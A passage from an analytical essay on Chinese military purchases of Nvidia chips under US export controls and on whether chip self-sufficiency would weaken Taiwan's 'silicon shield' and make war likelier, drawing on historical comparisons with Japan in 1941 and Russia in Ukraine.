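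The purchases continued after the controls of October 2022. In January 2024 Reuters reported that a unit of the People's Liberation Army in Wuxi had asked for three Nvidia A100s and then one H100. The Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close military ties, had bought six A100s to train a model. So few chips are useful for research but could not train a leading language model.

By 2025 some military buyers were turning to Chinese chips, though many of the hundreds of research papers, patents and purchasing records that Reuters reported on that October still mentioned Nvidia hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had studied several hundred military tenders, told Reuters that more contractors were claiming to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's AI chips. A claim in a bid is weaker evidence than a delivered machine, and public tenders don't include secret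 purchases.

China's military would probably get the computing power it needed in an embargo, because the government could take it from civilian users. A cluster of 50,000 accelerators is about 3 percent of what Huawei will make in 2026. Cutting off AI chips would therefore hurt Chinese internet companies more than the armed forces, unless military AI came to need a large share of the country's computing power.

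### Does self-sufficiency make war likelier?

Some analysts fear that a self-sufficient China would be more willing to attack Taiwan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that self-sufficiency would weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that China will not risk a war that would cut off its supply of Taiwanese chips. A secure domestic supply would also reduce the harm to China from the embargo that would probably follow an invasion. On this view, export controls that slow Chinese chipmakers help keep the peace.

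Others think the controls themselves weaken the shield. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (2025) that China has less to lose from the destruction of TSMC if it can't buy TSMC's best chips anyway. The United States would lose much more, since its AI companies depend on those chips. He would rather let Chinese companies use TSMC again and restrict the machines that could help them replace it.

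Both arguments assume that dependence on Taiwan's chips restrains Beijing. They differ over whether Chinese factories or American rules are doing more to end that dependence. Today's controls reduce it by denying China Taiwan's most advanced chips, but also prolong it by making it harder for China to build its own.

The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence on trade encourages peace only while a country expects the trade to continue. A country that expects to be cut off from vital supplies may go to war before it grows weaker. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off sales in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December.

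At least one Chinese economist has reasoned this way in public. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist of a research centre under China's main economic planning agency, said that if the West sanctioned China as it had Russia, China "must seize TSMC". Her remark shows that the idea exists in official circles, though not that the leadership shares it. A captured TSMC would also be of little use without foreign parts and materials.

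The comparison with Japan is limited because China can't seize the hundreds of foreign suppliers that an advanced chip depends on, the way Japan could hope to seize oil fields in Southeast Asia. China also still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, so American controls have removed only part of its reason for restraint.

Chips may matter less to Beijing's decision on whether to go to war over Taiwan than either side of this debate supposes. China's leaders claimed Taiwan long before the island made chips, and Bloomberg's estimate of a 16.7 percent loss includes trade and financial damage that Chinese fabs could not prevent. Russia invaded Ukraine although it depended on foreign chips and earned much of its income from selling energy to Europe. If Beijing were close to choosing war for other reasons, a secure chip supply would remove one objection, but China would still lose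 trade and risk military defeat.
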